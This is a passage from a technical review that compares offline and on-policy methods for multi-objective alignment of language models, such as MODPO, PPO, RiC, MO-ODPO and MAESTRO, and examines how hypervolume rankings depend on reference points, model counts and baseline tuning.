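Gu and colleagues count the last three methods as offline and conclude that offline training handles multi-objective alignment especially well. Of the three, only MODPO learns from stored responses alone. Gu and colleagues also tested a purely offline version of ParetoHqD, without its second stage. Adding that stage, as in the full method that reached a hypervolume of 0.7526, moved the front outward, so some of ParetoHqD's lead comes from generated text.

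MODPO and PPO are the fairest pair to compare because they used the same base model and scorer, and each contributed five models. Gu and colleagues also had no stake in which method did better. MODPO's lead is in the same direction as Zhou and colleagues' results, and it looks larger than the near-tie they found on safety at β = 0.1.

The PPO result calls for some caution, however, because about a third of the PPO models' answers had collapsed into repetition or a few words. Rewarded Soups and multi-objective decoding combine models trained with PPO, and their hypervolumes were close to PPO's. A fault in the PPO training would have lowered all three hypervolumes, so they aren't independent evidence against on-policy training.

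On the Reddit summaries, ParetoHqD again had the best front, while MODPO and RiC covered only a limited range of trade-offs. Gu and colleagues attribute MODPO's limited range to its main objective, whose labels dominate the training signal, and RiC's to the way it turns weights into target scores. With two objectives, RiC sets the target to the highest possible score for any objective weighted above 0.5, so raising a weight from 0.6 to 0.9 changes only the other objective's target.

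Gu and colleagues also ran the assistant task with humor as a third objective. ParetoHqD did well on this task too, but they couldn't include MODPO because the dataset has no preference pairs for humor. On the two-objective task, ParetoHqD also used the fewest GPU-hours of any method, 56 compared with 2,273 for PPO.

RiC's second place may not hold in other settings. In newer experiments by Lee and colleagues, a single model trained with PPO performed much better than the other single-model methods, including RiC.

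### How the reference point changes the ranking

The choice of reference point can change which of two sets of models has the higher hypervolume. Suppose one set contains a single balanced model that scores (0.6, 0.6), and the other contains two specialized models that score (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9). With the reference point at (0, 0), the balanced model has a hypervolume of 0.36 and the specialized pair has 0.32. With the reference point at (−0.5, −0.5), the balanced model has 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. Each specialized model dominates a rectangle of 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98, and the two rectangles overlap in a square of 0.49, so the pair has a higher hypervolume of 1.47.

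A more distant reference point adds a long strip to the hypervolume along each axis, even though the models haven't changed. The size of each strip depends on the best score on one objective, so this favors extreme models.

A dominating set always has the larger hypervolume, so changing the reference point can reverse the order of two sets only when neither dominates the other, as here. MODPO's 34% lead is therefore specific to the reference point that Gu and colleagues used, and MODPO is certain to lead at other reference points only if its front dominates PPO's throughout.

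Some multi-objective researchers report a second measure for this reason. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses expected utility, which needs no reference point. Expected utility is the weighted reward that a user with weights w would get from the model meant for those weights, averaged over many values of w. If users pick the better of the two specialized models for their own weights, and all weights are equally common, the pair has an expected utility of 0.725, compared with 0.6 for the balanced model. Adding a constant to either objective's scores would change both figures by the same amount, so the pair would still score higher.

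Expected utility, on the other hand, depends on how the rewards are scaled. If one reward model's scores range ten times as widely as another's, that objective dominates the average. Rescaling an objective doesn't affect comparisons by hypervolume, because it multiplies every method's hypervolume by the same amount, provided the reference point is rescaled too.

*LEMUR* (2026) pairs hypervolume with sparsity, which measures how evenly the points are spread along the front. Sparsity alone is misleading, since a front that has shrunk to a single point gets a good score.

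### How the number of models changes the ranking

Hypervolume also tends to grow with the number of models, even when the extra models are no better. Suppose a method can reach every point on the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). If the developer trains n evenly spaced models, their hypervolume from (0, 0) is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

Five models score a hypervolume of 0.375 and eleven score 0.45, which is 20% more for the same underlying front. The difference is smaller when the front bulges outward. On a quarter circle, with points at equal angles, eleven models score about 12% more than five.

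This affects every comparison in the table between a method with five weight vectors and one with eleven. Gu and colleagues used five for PPO and MODPO because of the compute needed to train them. A 20% increase would take PPO from 0.378 to about 0.453, still far below RiC and ParetoHqD. The same increase would take MODPO to about 0.609, close to RiC's 0.6325. The real fronts aren't straight lines, so this adjustment is rough, but it suggests that the number of models could explain most of the gap between MODPO and RiC. It can't explain ParetoHqD's lead over either method.

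Joining neighboring points with straight lines and measuring the whole area underneath reduces the effect. This is reasonable because a developer with two models can send each request to one of them at random, and the average scores will fall on the line between the two. Measured this way, the five models and the eleven models both score 0.5. The specialized pair scores 0.565 from (0, 0), which puts it ahead of the balanced model at both reference points.

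But users may not want random routing. Someone who asks for a balance of helpfulness and safety probably doesn't want reckless answers half the time and refusals the other half.

### UC-MOA's comparison with PPO

*UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also compared its method with multi-objective PPO, Rewarded Soups and RiC, but not with MODPO or any other method that trains only on stored pairs.

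UC-MOA describes users with utility functions instead of weights. A utility function takes a response's scores on all the objectives and returns one number for how much a certain kind of user would like the response. Cheng and colleagues train ten small neural networks as these functions. Each network's output increases with every score, and a training loss pushes the ten networks to differ. They then tag each stored response with the function under which it ranks highest among the responses, and fine-tune Llama-2 7B with the tags in the prompts. To get a particular trade-off, a user adds the matching tag to the prompt.

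After this offline stage, the model generates new responses, which Cheng and colleagues tag, filter and use for further training. They compared versions of the model with zero, one and two rounds of this further training. The versions trained on generated data consistently had better fronts than the offline version, and the second round improved them further. This is fairly direct evidence that new responses help, because the base model, the reward models and the tags stayed the same.

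Cheng and colleagues tested six pairs of objectives, three for an assistant and three for Reddit summaries. They plotted PPO's front for two pairs, harmlessness against humor and one of the summary pairs. In both, UC-MOA's front dominated those of PPO, Rewarded Soups and RiC. The plots for the other four pairs, which include helpfulness against harmlessness, omit PPO. In those plots, UC-MOA's front was furthest out overall, but it dominated RiC's only in some regions.

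Cheng and colleagues also asked twelve people to choose between answers from UC-MOA and RiC to five prompts that called for both humor and useful advice. UC-MOA won 46 of the 60 votes. The researchers report that a split this uneven would be very unlikely by chance, but their test treats the votes as independent. All twelve people judged the same five pairs of answers, so one unusually good or bad answer could have affected twelve votes.

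### MOPO's comparison without a PPO front

MOPO, the method in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, is the strongest candidate for a purely offline winner because it never generates new responses. It calculates how much more or less likely each stored response should become to meet its thresholds on the secondary objectives, then trains the model to imitate the responses, weighting each by that amount. Every 500 steps, it replaces the reference model with the recently trained model and resets the thresholds to match that model's performance.

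The baselines were MODPO, RiC, DPO trained on the pairs where both objectives agree, and PARM, which steers generation with a reward model that takes the user's preferences into account. The stated reason for omitting multi-objective PPO is that RiC had already outperformed it in earlier work. Any conclusion about PPO from these experiments is therefore indirect.

With Zephyr-7B as the starting model, MOPO scored 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.51 for harmlessness. RiC scored 0.43 and 0.46, and MODPO scored 0.35 and 0.33. MOPO's lead over PARM was less consistent. With Mistral-7B, PARM scored higher for helpfulness (0.48 to 0.45), and both scored 0.47 for harmlessness. RiC did at least as well as MODPO on both objectives with all five starting models, the same order Gu and colleagues found.

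Two details make the MODPO scores harder to interpret. The list of training settings includes a PPO step for MODPO, although the published method has none. This may be a labeling error, since the experiments also include ordinary PPO runs. MOPO's reference model also changes, which lets MOPO drift further from the starting model than a method with a fixed reference, so MOPO and MODPO may not have drifted equally far.

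The plotted fronts also differ from those in the other studies. Each point shows the average scores on one of six clusters of test prompts, so differences between points reflect both how easy the prompts were and which trade-off the model made.

PPO does appear in an experiment with three objectives, but only in runs that each optimize a single reward. These are the results for Zephyr-7B:

| Method | Helpfulness | Humor | Harmlessness |
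|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| PPO, humor only | −0.81 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| PPO, harmlessness only | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| RiC | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Each PPO model has the highest score on its own objective, so none of the other methods dominates it. MOPO's scores are far better balanced across objectives. Sending a third of requests to each PPO model would give average scores of about −0.28, −0.27 and −0.07, well below MOPO's.

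Each PPO run in this comparison was trained on a single reward, so the other objectives had zero weight. Lee and colleagues point out that when an objective has zero weight, a policy can be optimal for its weights even if that objective could improve without making the others worse. These runs are therefore a poor guide to what PPO could achieve with weights of, say, one third each.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025), a doctoral thesis by MOPO's lead developer, adds a test on general instructions and safety. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of helpfulness, MOPO scored 16.3, PARM 14.7, RiC 13.2 and MODPO 7.3. On a combined safety score, MOPO got 64.7 and the other three got between 57.7 and 59.1. This test also had no PPO baseline.

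### Whether weighted sums miss part of the front

Gu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for their results, as does *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*. Most of the baselines, including PPO and MODPO, combine the objectives in a weighted sum. Both papers argue that no choice of weights will find the trade-offs on a concave part of the front, where it curves inward.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A scores (1, 0), B scores (0, 1) and C scores (0.4, 0.4). Neither A nor B dominates C, so C is a legitimate compromise. But C never has the highest weighted score, because with weights that sum to 1 it always gets 0.4, while the better of A and B gets at least 0.5.

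The argument works for choosing single responses, but PPO and MODPO train policies, which can mix responses. A policy that answers A and B half the time each averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than C on both objectives. Mixing removes any other concave region in the same way, so the front in Zhong and colleagues' convexity proof has none for weighted sums to miss.

The KL penalty also prevents the policy from jumping between A and B. With a reference model that gives each response a probability of one third, and β = 0.1, these are the average scores of the best policy:

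| Weight on the first objective | Average scores |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.48, 0.48) |
| 0.6 | (0.83, 0.15) |
| 0.7 | (0.95, 0.04) |

Intermediate trade-offs exist, but they are concentrated in a narrow range of weights. Training at 0.55 gives (0.68, 0.29), for example, but a developer who trains only at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 would find large gaps between the models and might conclude that weighted sums can't fill them.

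Concavity can still arise in two ways, the first of which is in the data. ParetoHqD selects individual responses, and a version that selected them by weighted score would miss the concave part of a front. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this on a subset of HH-RLHF that they constructed to have a concave front. But the responses in the original dataset form a convex front, and selecting by direction still produced a wider range of models than selecting by weighted score. So concavity doesn't explain ParetoHqD's advantage on the original dataset. A better explanation, also from Gu and colleagues, is that very different responses can have the same weighted score, and the top 100 responses for one set of weights overlap heavily with the top 100 for the next.

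The other source is a restricted set of models. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* proves that averaging the parameters of single-objective models can't always produce the best policy for a given set of weights. In its example, the averaging coefficients would have to sum to at least 1.39, but by definition they sum to 1. The proof covers methods like Rewarded Soups. The paper also applies it to MODPO, although MODPO doesn't average parameters.

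The same paper illustrates the supposed failure of weighted sums with a toy problem, in which a policy receives a number x and outputs a number y, both between 0 and 1. In one version, the rewards are (x + y)² and log((1 + x)/(1 + y)). When x is 0, they become y² and −log(1 + y), and their front does curve inward. If the second reward must be at least −0.405, the best single output is y = 0.5, which gives a first reward of 0.25. A policy that outputs y = 1 about 58% of the time and y = 0 otherwise has the same average second reward, but an average first reward of 0.58. The constrained solution that the paper presents as close to the front is therefore well inside it once policies can randomize.

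MOPO itself turns out to use a weighted sum. Its best policy has the form

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{p(y) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, q_k(y)}{\tau}\right)$$

where p(y) is the chance that response y beats an alternative on the main objective, q_k(y) is the same chance on objective k, and τ plays the role of β. This is the KL-penalized solution for a weighted sum, with weights λ_k that the algorithm adjusts until each threshold is met. Thresholds may be easier for a developer to choose than weights, and they give more direct control over where a model ends up on the front. But they don't open up a region that weights can't reach.

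Cheng and colleagues tested whether the curvature of UC-MOA's utility functions matters by replacing them with linear ones. The fronts were still good, though somewhat worse. They drew the linear weights from a unit circle. If that means the whole circle, about three-quarters of the functions would have favored lower scores on at least one objective, and this could explain the difference even if curvature had no effect.

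Curved utility functions can represent some preferences that weighted sums can't. A user who wants every answer to be reasonably helpful and reasonably safe would choose C over a coin flip between A and B, even though the coin flip has better averages. A function that returns the lower of each answer's two scores represents this preference, giving C 0.4 and the coin flip 0. The hypervolumes and most of the fronts in these studies use scores averaged over many responses, so they would rank the coin flip higher.

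## The case that on-policy training reaches a better front

ParetoHqD and UC-MOA, which led two of the comparisons above, improved after training on newly generated responses. On-policy training extends this by having the model generate new responses at every step.

The best evidence that on-policy training reaches a better front comes from two studies. Each trained a prompt-conditioned policy, a single model that reads the weight vector in its prompt and can therefore handle many trade-offs. One study applied DPO's loss to freshly sampled pairs, and the other used PPO. Both reported better fronts than RiC and Rewarded Soups.

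### Online DPO with the weights in the prompt

*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MO-ODPO. Each training step starts with a prompt and a weight vector drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which covers non-negative numbers that sum to one. The weights are rounded to one decimal place. The distribution's parameter α controls how balanced the draws are. With two objectives and α = 1, all weights are equally likely, so 20% of draws give the first objective a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. This share falls to about 13% at α = 0.5, because more draws land near the extremes, and rises to about 47% at α = 5.

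A short text before the prompt gives the weights, and the current model generates two responses to the combined input. Reward models score both responses on each objective, using the original prompt without the weights. The response with the higher weighted score becomes y⁺, the other becomes y⁻, and an ordinary DPO step updates the model on the pair.

Suppose the first response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and the second scores 0.5 and 0.7. At weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the weighted scores are 0.76 and 0.54, so the first response wins. With the weights reversed, they are 0.34 and 0.66, and the second wins. The model learns to follow the weights because the same pair pushes it in opposite directions when they change. If the first response had been better on both objectives, it would have won at every weight, and the model would have learned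 nothing about the trade-off from the pair.

Only the order of the two weighted scores affects the label, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.22. As in the simulated MODPO experiments, the higher-scoring response always wins, so the loss does not limit how far an unrestricted model could drift from the reference model. It is therefore important to check whether MO-ODPO gets its higher rewards by drifting more.

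### The fronts with PaLM 2

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, trained two sizes of the company's PaLM 2 model, XS and the smaller XXS. They used HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries, with rewards scaled to run from roughly 0 to 1. On the summaries, one reward model favored comprehensive summaries and the other favored short ones that the post fully supported. They plotted fronts at eleven weight vectors for MO-ODPO and four other methods:

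- RiC
- Rewarded Soups
- *Prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning*, which puts the weights in the prompt as MO-ODPO does but trains on the weighted reward directly
- *Online DPO soups*, which trains one model per objective with on-policy DPO and averages their parameters

For reinforcement learning, these experiments used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. It scales each update by how far a response's reward exceeds a baseline, and it has no clipping.

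MO-ODPO's front dominated those of RiC, Rewarded Soups and prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning on both datasets and at both model sizes. Online DPO soups had a very wide front and the highest score on each single objective, but their intermediate trade-offs were worse than MO-ODPO's because each specialized model did poorly on the objective it wasn't trained for.

All of these methods except RiC are fully on-policy, so most of the comparison is between kinds of on-policy training. The two soups differ only in how their component models were trained, and the DPO soup reached higher rewards than the REINFORCE soup. Some of MO-ODPO's lead over the reinforcement learning methods, which also sampled fresh responses, therefore probably comes from its loss or from a weak REINFORCE baseline.

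RiC is the only one of the four that starts from stored responses. On the summaries, MO-ODPO already had higher rewards than RiC after one epoch. Its front was narrow at that point but widened with further training. RiC's front was wide early on and then stopped improving. Gupta and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning may be the reason.

MO-ODPO's coverage depended on α. On HH-RLHF, a low α produced a model that was either helpful or harmless, with little in between. On the summaries, a high α produced nearly the same trade-off regardless of the weights. Gupta and colleagues tried five values and chose 1.0 for HH-RLHF and 0.7 for the summaries.

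MO-ODPO also stayed ahead after the fronts were adjusted for drift. The published formula for this adjustment adds the KL divergence to the reward, whereas a penalty would subtract it. This is probably a misprint, but if the plots used the formula as written, the adjustment rewarded drift.

A second adjustment subtracted 0.002 from the reward for every token, so 50 extra tokens lowered it by 0.1. MO-ODPO still dominated, but the fronts were much closer together. Its responses were longer on average, so length accounts for part of the original lead. Each result comes from a single training run, so the size of the remaining lead is uncertain. An outside language model also preferred MO-ODPO's answers to those of each baseline.

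### The direct comparison with MODPO

The main comparison leaves out methods that train one model per weight vector, but a supplement includes them. Gupta and colleagues trained models at five weight vectors with each of REINFORCE, on-policy DPO and MODPO.

MO-ODPO's single model roughly matched the five on-policy DPO models and dominated the five REINFORCE models. MODPO's front was strong on HH-RLHF but poor on summarization. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the training data for the two summary reward models were too dissimilar for MODPO to combine.

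The most informative comparison is between MODPO and on-policy DPO. Both trained one model per weight vector for one epoch, with a DPO-style loss and the same five vectors, so the main difference was where the responses came from. Fresh responses clearly helped on the summaries. On HH-RLHF, MODPO did well without them, which fits Gu and colleagues' results on the same dataset.

The on-policy models still had one advantage, because the reward models that scored the fronts had also labeled their training pairs. The on-policy models were therefore trained directly for the final scores, while MODPO used a reward model for one objective and stored labels for the other.

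The REINFORCE result is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because each REINFORCE model trained for only one epoch, compared with two for MO-ODPO, and PPO might have done better. The supplement also presents the fronts only as plots, so it doesn't quantify the differences.

### How MAESTRO decides which weights to train on

In the second study, an October 2026 paper, Lee and colleagues present MAESTRO, which also trains one prompt-conditioned policy but uses PPO and adjusts the distribution of weights during training. Each prompt starts with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective.

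Lee and colleagues argue that training on weights drawn from a fixed distribution can neglect the hard ones. Suppose hard weights make up 10% of the draws. A change that raises the weighted reward by 0.1 on the other 90% and lowers it by 0.1 on the hard ones raises the average by 0.08, so training to maximize the average will favor it. Nobody knows in advance which weights will be hard, and the set of hard weights can change as the model improves.

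MAESTRO gives the Dirichlet distribution a separate α for each objective. All start at 1, and an "adversary" updates them to make the policy's task harder.

First, the adversary draws weights for eight prompts, and the policy responds. For each objective, every response gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well it compares with the other seven. This keeps an objective with large raw rewards from dominating. Let Rⱼ be the weighted sum of these relative scores for response j, and b their average over the batch. The adversary computes

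$$g_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} (R_j - b)\big(\log w_{j,i} - \mathbb{E}[\log w_i]\big), \qquad \alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta g_i}$$

where w_{j,i} is the weight of objective i in draw j, the expectation is over the current distribution, and η is a step size of 0.1 (0.3 with three objectives). If responses do badly whenever objective i has a high weight, gᵢ is negative and αᵢ grows, so later draws give that objective more weight.

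Suppose a batch has two weight vectors, (0.2, 0.8) with a score of 0.3 and (0.8, 0.2) with a score of 0.7, and both α's are 1. Then g is about 0.139 for the first objective and −0.139 for the second. The α's become 0.986 and 1.014, and the second objective's average weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.507. Each step is small, but repeated steps in the same direction add up.

In the second part, PPO trains the policy using weights from the updated distribution and a separate value head for each objective.

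The adversary picks weights where the score is low, but a low score isn't always a sign of poor training. Suppose the best helpful model scores (0.9, 0.2), the best harmless model scores (0.2, 0.9) and the best balanced model scores (0.6, 0.6). Users who care about only one objective get a weighted reward of 0.9, and users who weight both equally get 0.6. All three models are optimal for their weights, yet the adversary would keep shifting training toward the balanced weights. Comparing each score with the best achievable at those weights would measure undertraining directly, but finding the best score would require a separate training run for every weight vector. Lee and colleagues describe the update as a heuristic and justify it by its results.

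### MAESTRO's results

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on BeaverTails and on the Reddit summaries with five random seeds. The table gives the average hypervolume and its standard deviation.

| Method | BeaverTails, harmless and helpful | BeaverTails, humorous and helpful | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 ± 0.22 | 8.87 ± 0.28 | 1.48 ± 0.11 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 ± 0.11 | 6.98 ± 0.37 | 1.47 ± 0.03 |
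| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 ± 0.08 | 5.54 ± 0.14 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| Panacea | 7.72 ± 0.32 | 4.46 ± 0.09 | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| RiC | 6.60 ± 0.22 | 4.55 ± 0.49 | 1.32 ± 0.04 |

Bone Soups is a variant of Rewarded Soups that trains each component model on an uneven mix of objectives, here 70% and 30%, before averaging the models. On harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO's hypervolume was 12% larger than Bone Soups', a gap about five times the standard deviation of MAESTRO's results. On the summaries, the two hypervolumes were nearly equal.

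MAESTRO used the same PPO settings as the two soup methods, including the KL penalty. It had a better front than Bone Soups at all three learning rates that Lee and colleagues tried, so a lucky choice of learning rate doesn't explain the result. It stayed ahead when evaluated with reward models that none of the methods had trained on, and it took the least compute to train.

The adversary seems to explain only part of this success. On HH-RLHF, Lee and colleagues replaced it with fixed distributions at α = 0.5, 1 and 5. For harmlessness and helpfulness, α = 5 covered as wide a range as MAESTRO, with somewhat worse trade-offs. For humor and helpfulness, α = 5 was the worst of the three, and MAESTRO's lead over all of them was much larger. The adversary's main benefit is that developers don't have to find a good α for each pair of objectives.

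MAESTRO's training also taught the model to follow weights in a way that carried over to a new pair of objectives. Lee and colleagues took a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, changed only the text in front of the prompts, and tested it on humor and helpfulness. It covered most of a front, while the model before PPO, given the same instructions, covered a range only a fifth to a quarter as wide.

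However, none of the methods in the study's table learns only from stored responses, which is an important gap in its evidence against offline training. The study omits MODPO, even though Zhou and colleagues first tested it on the same dataset, BeaverTails.

The seed tables also leave out per-weight PPO, which would have needed 11 runs for each seed, or 55 for each pair of objectives. Lee and colleagues do plot a front for it and report that MAESTRO matched or exceeded that front on the assistant tasks. In one test on the summaries, with a different reward model for quality, per-weight PPO covered slightly more of the range. MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every weight there, and even the separate PPO models differed only a little. The two reward models ranked responses almost independently, so there was little trade-off to learn.

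### Why RiC's ranking changes

RiC had the lowest hypervolume in the first column of Lee and colleagues' table, 25% below Rewarded Soups, but Gu and colleagues found that RiC's hypervolume was 75% larger than that of Rewarded Soups. Both studies used Llama-2 7B and eleven weight vectors for each method, so neither the base model nor the number of weight vectors explains the conflict.

| Study | Dataset and objectives | RiC | Rewarded Soups |
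|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | HH-RLHF, harmless and helpful | 0.633 | 0.361 |
| *One Model for All* | HH-RLHF, harmless and helpful | 9.257 | 8.905 |
| *One Model for All* | HH-RLHF, humorous and helpful | 6.692 | 6.100 |
| Lee and colleagues | BeaverTails, harmless and helpful | 6.603 | 8.790 |
| Lee and colleagues | BeaverTails, humorous and helpful | 4.547 | 5.540 |
| Lee and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 1.321 | 0.923 |

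RiC was ahead on HH-RLHF and the summaries, and behind only on BeaverTails. Lee and colleagues themselves found RiC 43% ahead on the summaries, so they are unlikely to have run it badly.

The dataset is therefore the most obvious possible cause. Lee and colleagues trained on about 161,000 examples from HH-RLHF but only 30,000 from BeaverTails, and a method that begins by imitating stored responses may suffer more from the smaller set. They suggest that the instructions placed before each prompt may also have less influence on the response because BeaverTails prompts are longer, but they didn't vary prompt length to test this.

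The studies also differed in other ways:

- **PPO training.** In Gu and colleagues' experiments, 31% of the answers from Rewarded Soups had collapsed. RiC's rate was higher still, at 42%, so counting collapsed answers doesn't explain its lead.
- **Score scales and reference points.** Gu and colleagues normalized the rewards before measuring hypervolume, and Lee and colleagues' reference point depends on the methods they compared. As shown earlier, the choice of reference point can reverse a ranking if neither front dominates the other.
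- **Repeated runs.** Lee and colleagues averaged five seeds, while the other two studies give one hypervolume per method. RiC's lead in *One Model for All* was only 4% for harmlessness and helpfulness, small enough that another seed might reverse it.

No experiment has changed just one of these factors, so the cause is still uncertain. Whatever the cause, the ranking can't show whether offline or on-policy training is better, because RiC uses both stored and generated responses.

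### Online DPO fails to spread on Llama-2 7B

Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce MO-ODPO. They had no code that would run in their setup, so they wrote their own version for Llama-2 7B. They tested three learning rates, three values of α and two KL penalty strengths, and chose among them using separate validation data. They kept the original loss, pair construction and prompt format, and scaled the rewards to roughly 0 to 1, as Gupta and colleagues had.

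The fronts stayed collapsed on both pairs of BeaverTails objectives. The model gave nearly the same trade-off whatever weights it received. Training for four epochs improved the scores slightly but didn't spread them out.

Lee and colleagues attribute MO-ODPO's collapse to the starting model. MO-ODPO learns about trade-offs only from pairs whose label depends on the weights, and there are few such pairs if the starting model's responses don't already differ on both objectives. The researchers note that the original study trained for longer and used a larger model with full fine-tuning, whereas they trained only LoRA adapters, a small set of added parameters. They therefore treat the collapse as a property of their own setup and leave MO-ODPO out of their tables.

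The explanation is plausible but incomplete. MAESTRO began from the same model, also trained only adapters, and still produced a wide front. The starting model could therefore learn the trade-offs from some form of on-policy training. PPO's updates depend on the size of the reward, so PPO can use small reward differences that MO-ODPO reduces to a win or a loss.

Model size probably doesn't explain the whole difference either, because Gupta and colleagues also got a strong front from the smaller PaLM 2 XXS. They trained for two epochs rather than four, but on HH-RLHF, which is about five times as large as the BeaverTails training set. Their models had also been instruction-tuned, which may have made them better at following the weights from the start.

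Another of Lee and colleagues' measurements, however, suggests that useful pairs aren't scarce. They scored the starting model's BeaverTails responses and found that the harmlessness and helpfulness models ranked two responses the same way only 26% of the time. For the other 74%, which response is favored would depend on the weights. But Lee and colleagues don't specify whether the two responses in each pair answered the same prompt, as MO-ODPO requires. Two responses to the same prompt may be much more alike.

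The failed reproduction weakens the claim that MO-ODPO works reliably across models. It doesn't show that stored pairs would have worked better, because Lee and colleagues never trained an offline DPO model for comparison.

### Other 2026 tests

*One Model for All*, published in April 2026, is a rare recent study that includes both per-weight PPO and an offline DPO method. Its method, MOC, is another prompt-conditioned policy trained with PPO. MOC penalizes the model when its normalized rewards are too far from the weight vector, so a user who asks for 70% helpfulness should get rewards in roughly that proportion.

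On HH-RLHF, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives, MOC had a hypervolume of 10.22, compared with 9.05 for per-weight PPO with five models and 3.75 for MODPO. This looks decisive for on-policy training, and it contradicts the 34% lead that Gu and colleagues found for MODPO on the same dataset.

However, the MODPO figure comes from a single model, trained with equal weights, because the researchers cite the cost of training more. A single model doesn't form a front, so its hypervolume is the area of one rectangle. On the straight-line front used earlier to show the effect of the number of models, one model in the middle would score 0.25 and five would score 0.375, so the single model would have 67% of the hypervolume of the five. MODPO had 41% of PPO's hypervolume. The missing models could therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it, and the MODPO model may also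 have been weak or unbalanced.

Developers of offline methods sometimes deliberately leave out on-policy ones. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) tests a new offline method, RACO, on Reddit summaries and BeaverTails, using Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Its baselines are DPO loss weighting and AMoPO, a newer offline method that the paper ranks ahead of others in MODPO's family. It excludes methods that need online sampling because they are "not directly comparable" with fully offline training. Lee and colleagues used the same two datasets later that year, but the two studies share no baselines.

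## Whether the PPO baselines were strong enough

In two studies, MODPO, an offline method trained only on stored preference pairs, matched or beat a full PPO front. Zhou and colleagues tested it on safety and question answering, and Gu and colleagues tested it on an assistant task. Both groups trained their own PPO baselines. A poorly tuned baseline is easy to beat, so the results support offline training only to the extent that the PPO runs were good.

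### The settings of the two baselines

| | Zhou and colleagues, safety | Zhou and colleagues, question answering | Gu and colleagues, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Alpaca-7B reproduction | LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on example answers | Llama-2 7B, fine-tuned on the training set |
| Reward models | Two linear heads on the reference model | Public models plus one linear head | Public models built on GPT-2 Large |
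| Parameters trained | LoRA adapters, rank 64 | LoRA adapters, rank 64 | LoRA adapters, rank 64, 8-bit |
| KL coefficient β | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.5 | Not listed |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | Not listed |
| Epochs | 3 | 3 | Not listed |
| Search over PPO settings | None described | None described | None described |
| Random seeds | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Zhou and colleagues gave PPO and MODPO the same optimizer, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. A learning rate that suits MODPO's classification loss may not suit PPO, which has noisier gradients and also trains a value model. The PPO-specific settings, such as a clipping limit of 0.2 and λ = 0.95, are common defaults.

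The safety runs were also short, with 375 updates from three epochs over 8,000 training examples in batches of 64. If PPO wrote one response per example, each run learned from about 24,000 responses. By comparison, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, sampled about 410,000 responses per run to train a tool-calling model. MODPO also had 375 updates, but its loss doesn't need exploration.

### What PPO's reward models could learn

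In the safety experiments, PPO's reward models were linear layers on top of the reference model's embeddings, so each computed a learned weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so if the embeddings stayed fixed, each reward model had about 4,096 parameters to learn.

MODPO and PPO's reward model were trained on the same labels, but MODPO could fit much subtler patterns in them. It represents the reward for its main objective, helpfulness, through the policy itself, and rank-64 adapters on the four attention matrices of all 32 layers have about 67 million parameters. The theoretical result that both methods reach the same policy requires that the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, and here they probably couldn't.

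The results fit this explanation. At β = 0.1, PPO did slightly better on harmlessness and MODPO generally did better on helpfulness. A simple head may be enough to recognize a refusal but not to judge how well an answer explains something. MODPO did about as well when it took its harmlessness margin from a linear head, which suggests that the simple head was adequate for harmlessness, at least on stored responses. Zhou and colleagues didn't try a linear head for helpfulness. Their own explanation, that helpful answers are harder to find by sampling, also fits the results.

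On question answering, however, the reward models used to train PPO also appear to have provided the final scores, so weak reward models can't explain why PPO lost. PPO was optimizing the test metric directly, while MODPO learned overall preference from human labels.

MODPO's front was ahead of PPO's at about the same KL divergence, which points to a problem with the PPO optimization. The PPO runs must have stopped short of the best policy for their own reward.

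Another experiment used relevance, factuality and completeness together, with no human preferences. Here Zhou and colleagues did try the coin-flip version of MODPO, putting all three rewards in the margin. Both methods therefore used the same reward models, and MODPO's front still dominated PPO's.

Zhou and colleagues take such results as evidence that PPO is hard to optimize with several rewards. A skeptic would say the results show only that one untuned configuration failed. Runs at a few other learning rates would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

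### Collapsed answers in the ParetoHqD comparison

Gu and colleagues counted how often each model's answers had collapsed. They flagged an answer if it had fewer than five words, or if a phrase of up to four words appeared more than three times. (Taken literally, the second rule would flag any answer containing "the" four times, so the actual count was probably stricter.)

| Model | Collapsed answers |
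|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B before fine-tuning | 18.63% |
| Supervised model | 35.74% |
| Multi-objective PPO | 35.39% |
| Rewarded Soups | 31.29% |
| Multi-objective decoding | 49.71% |
| RiC | 41.88% |
| MODPO | 13.99% |
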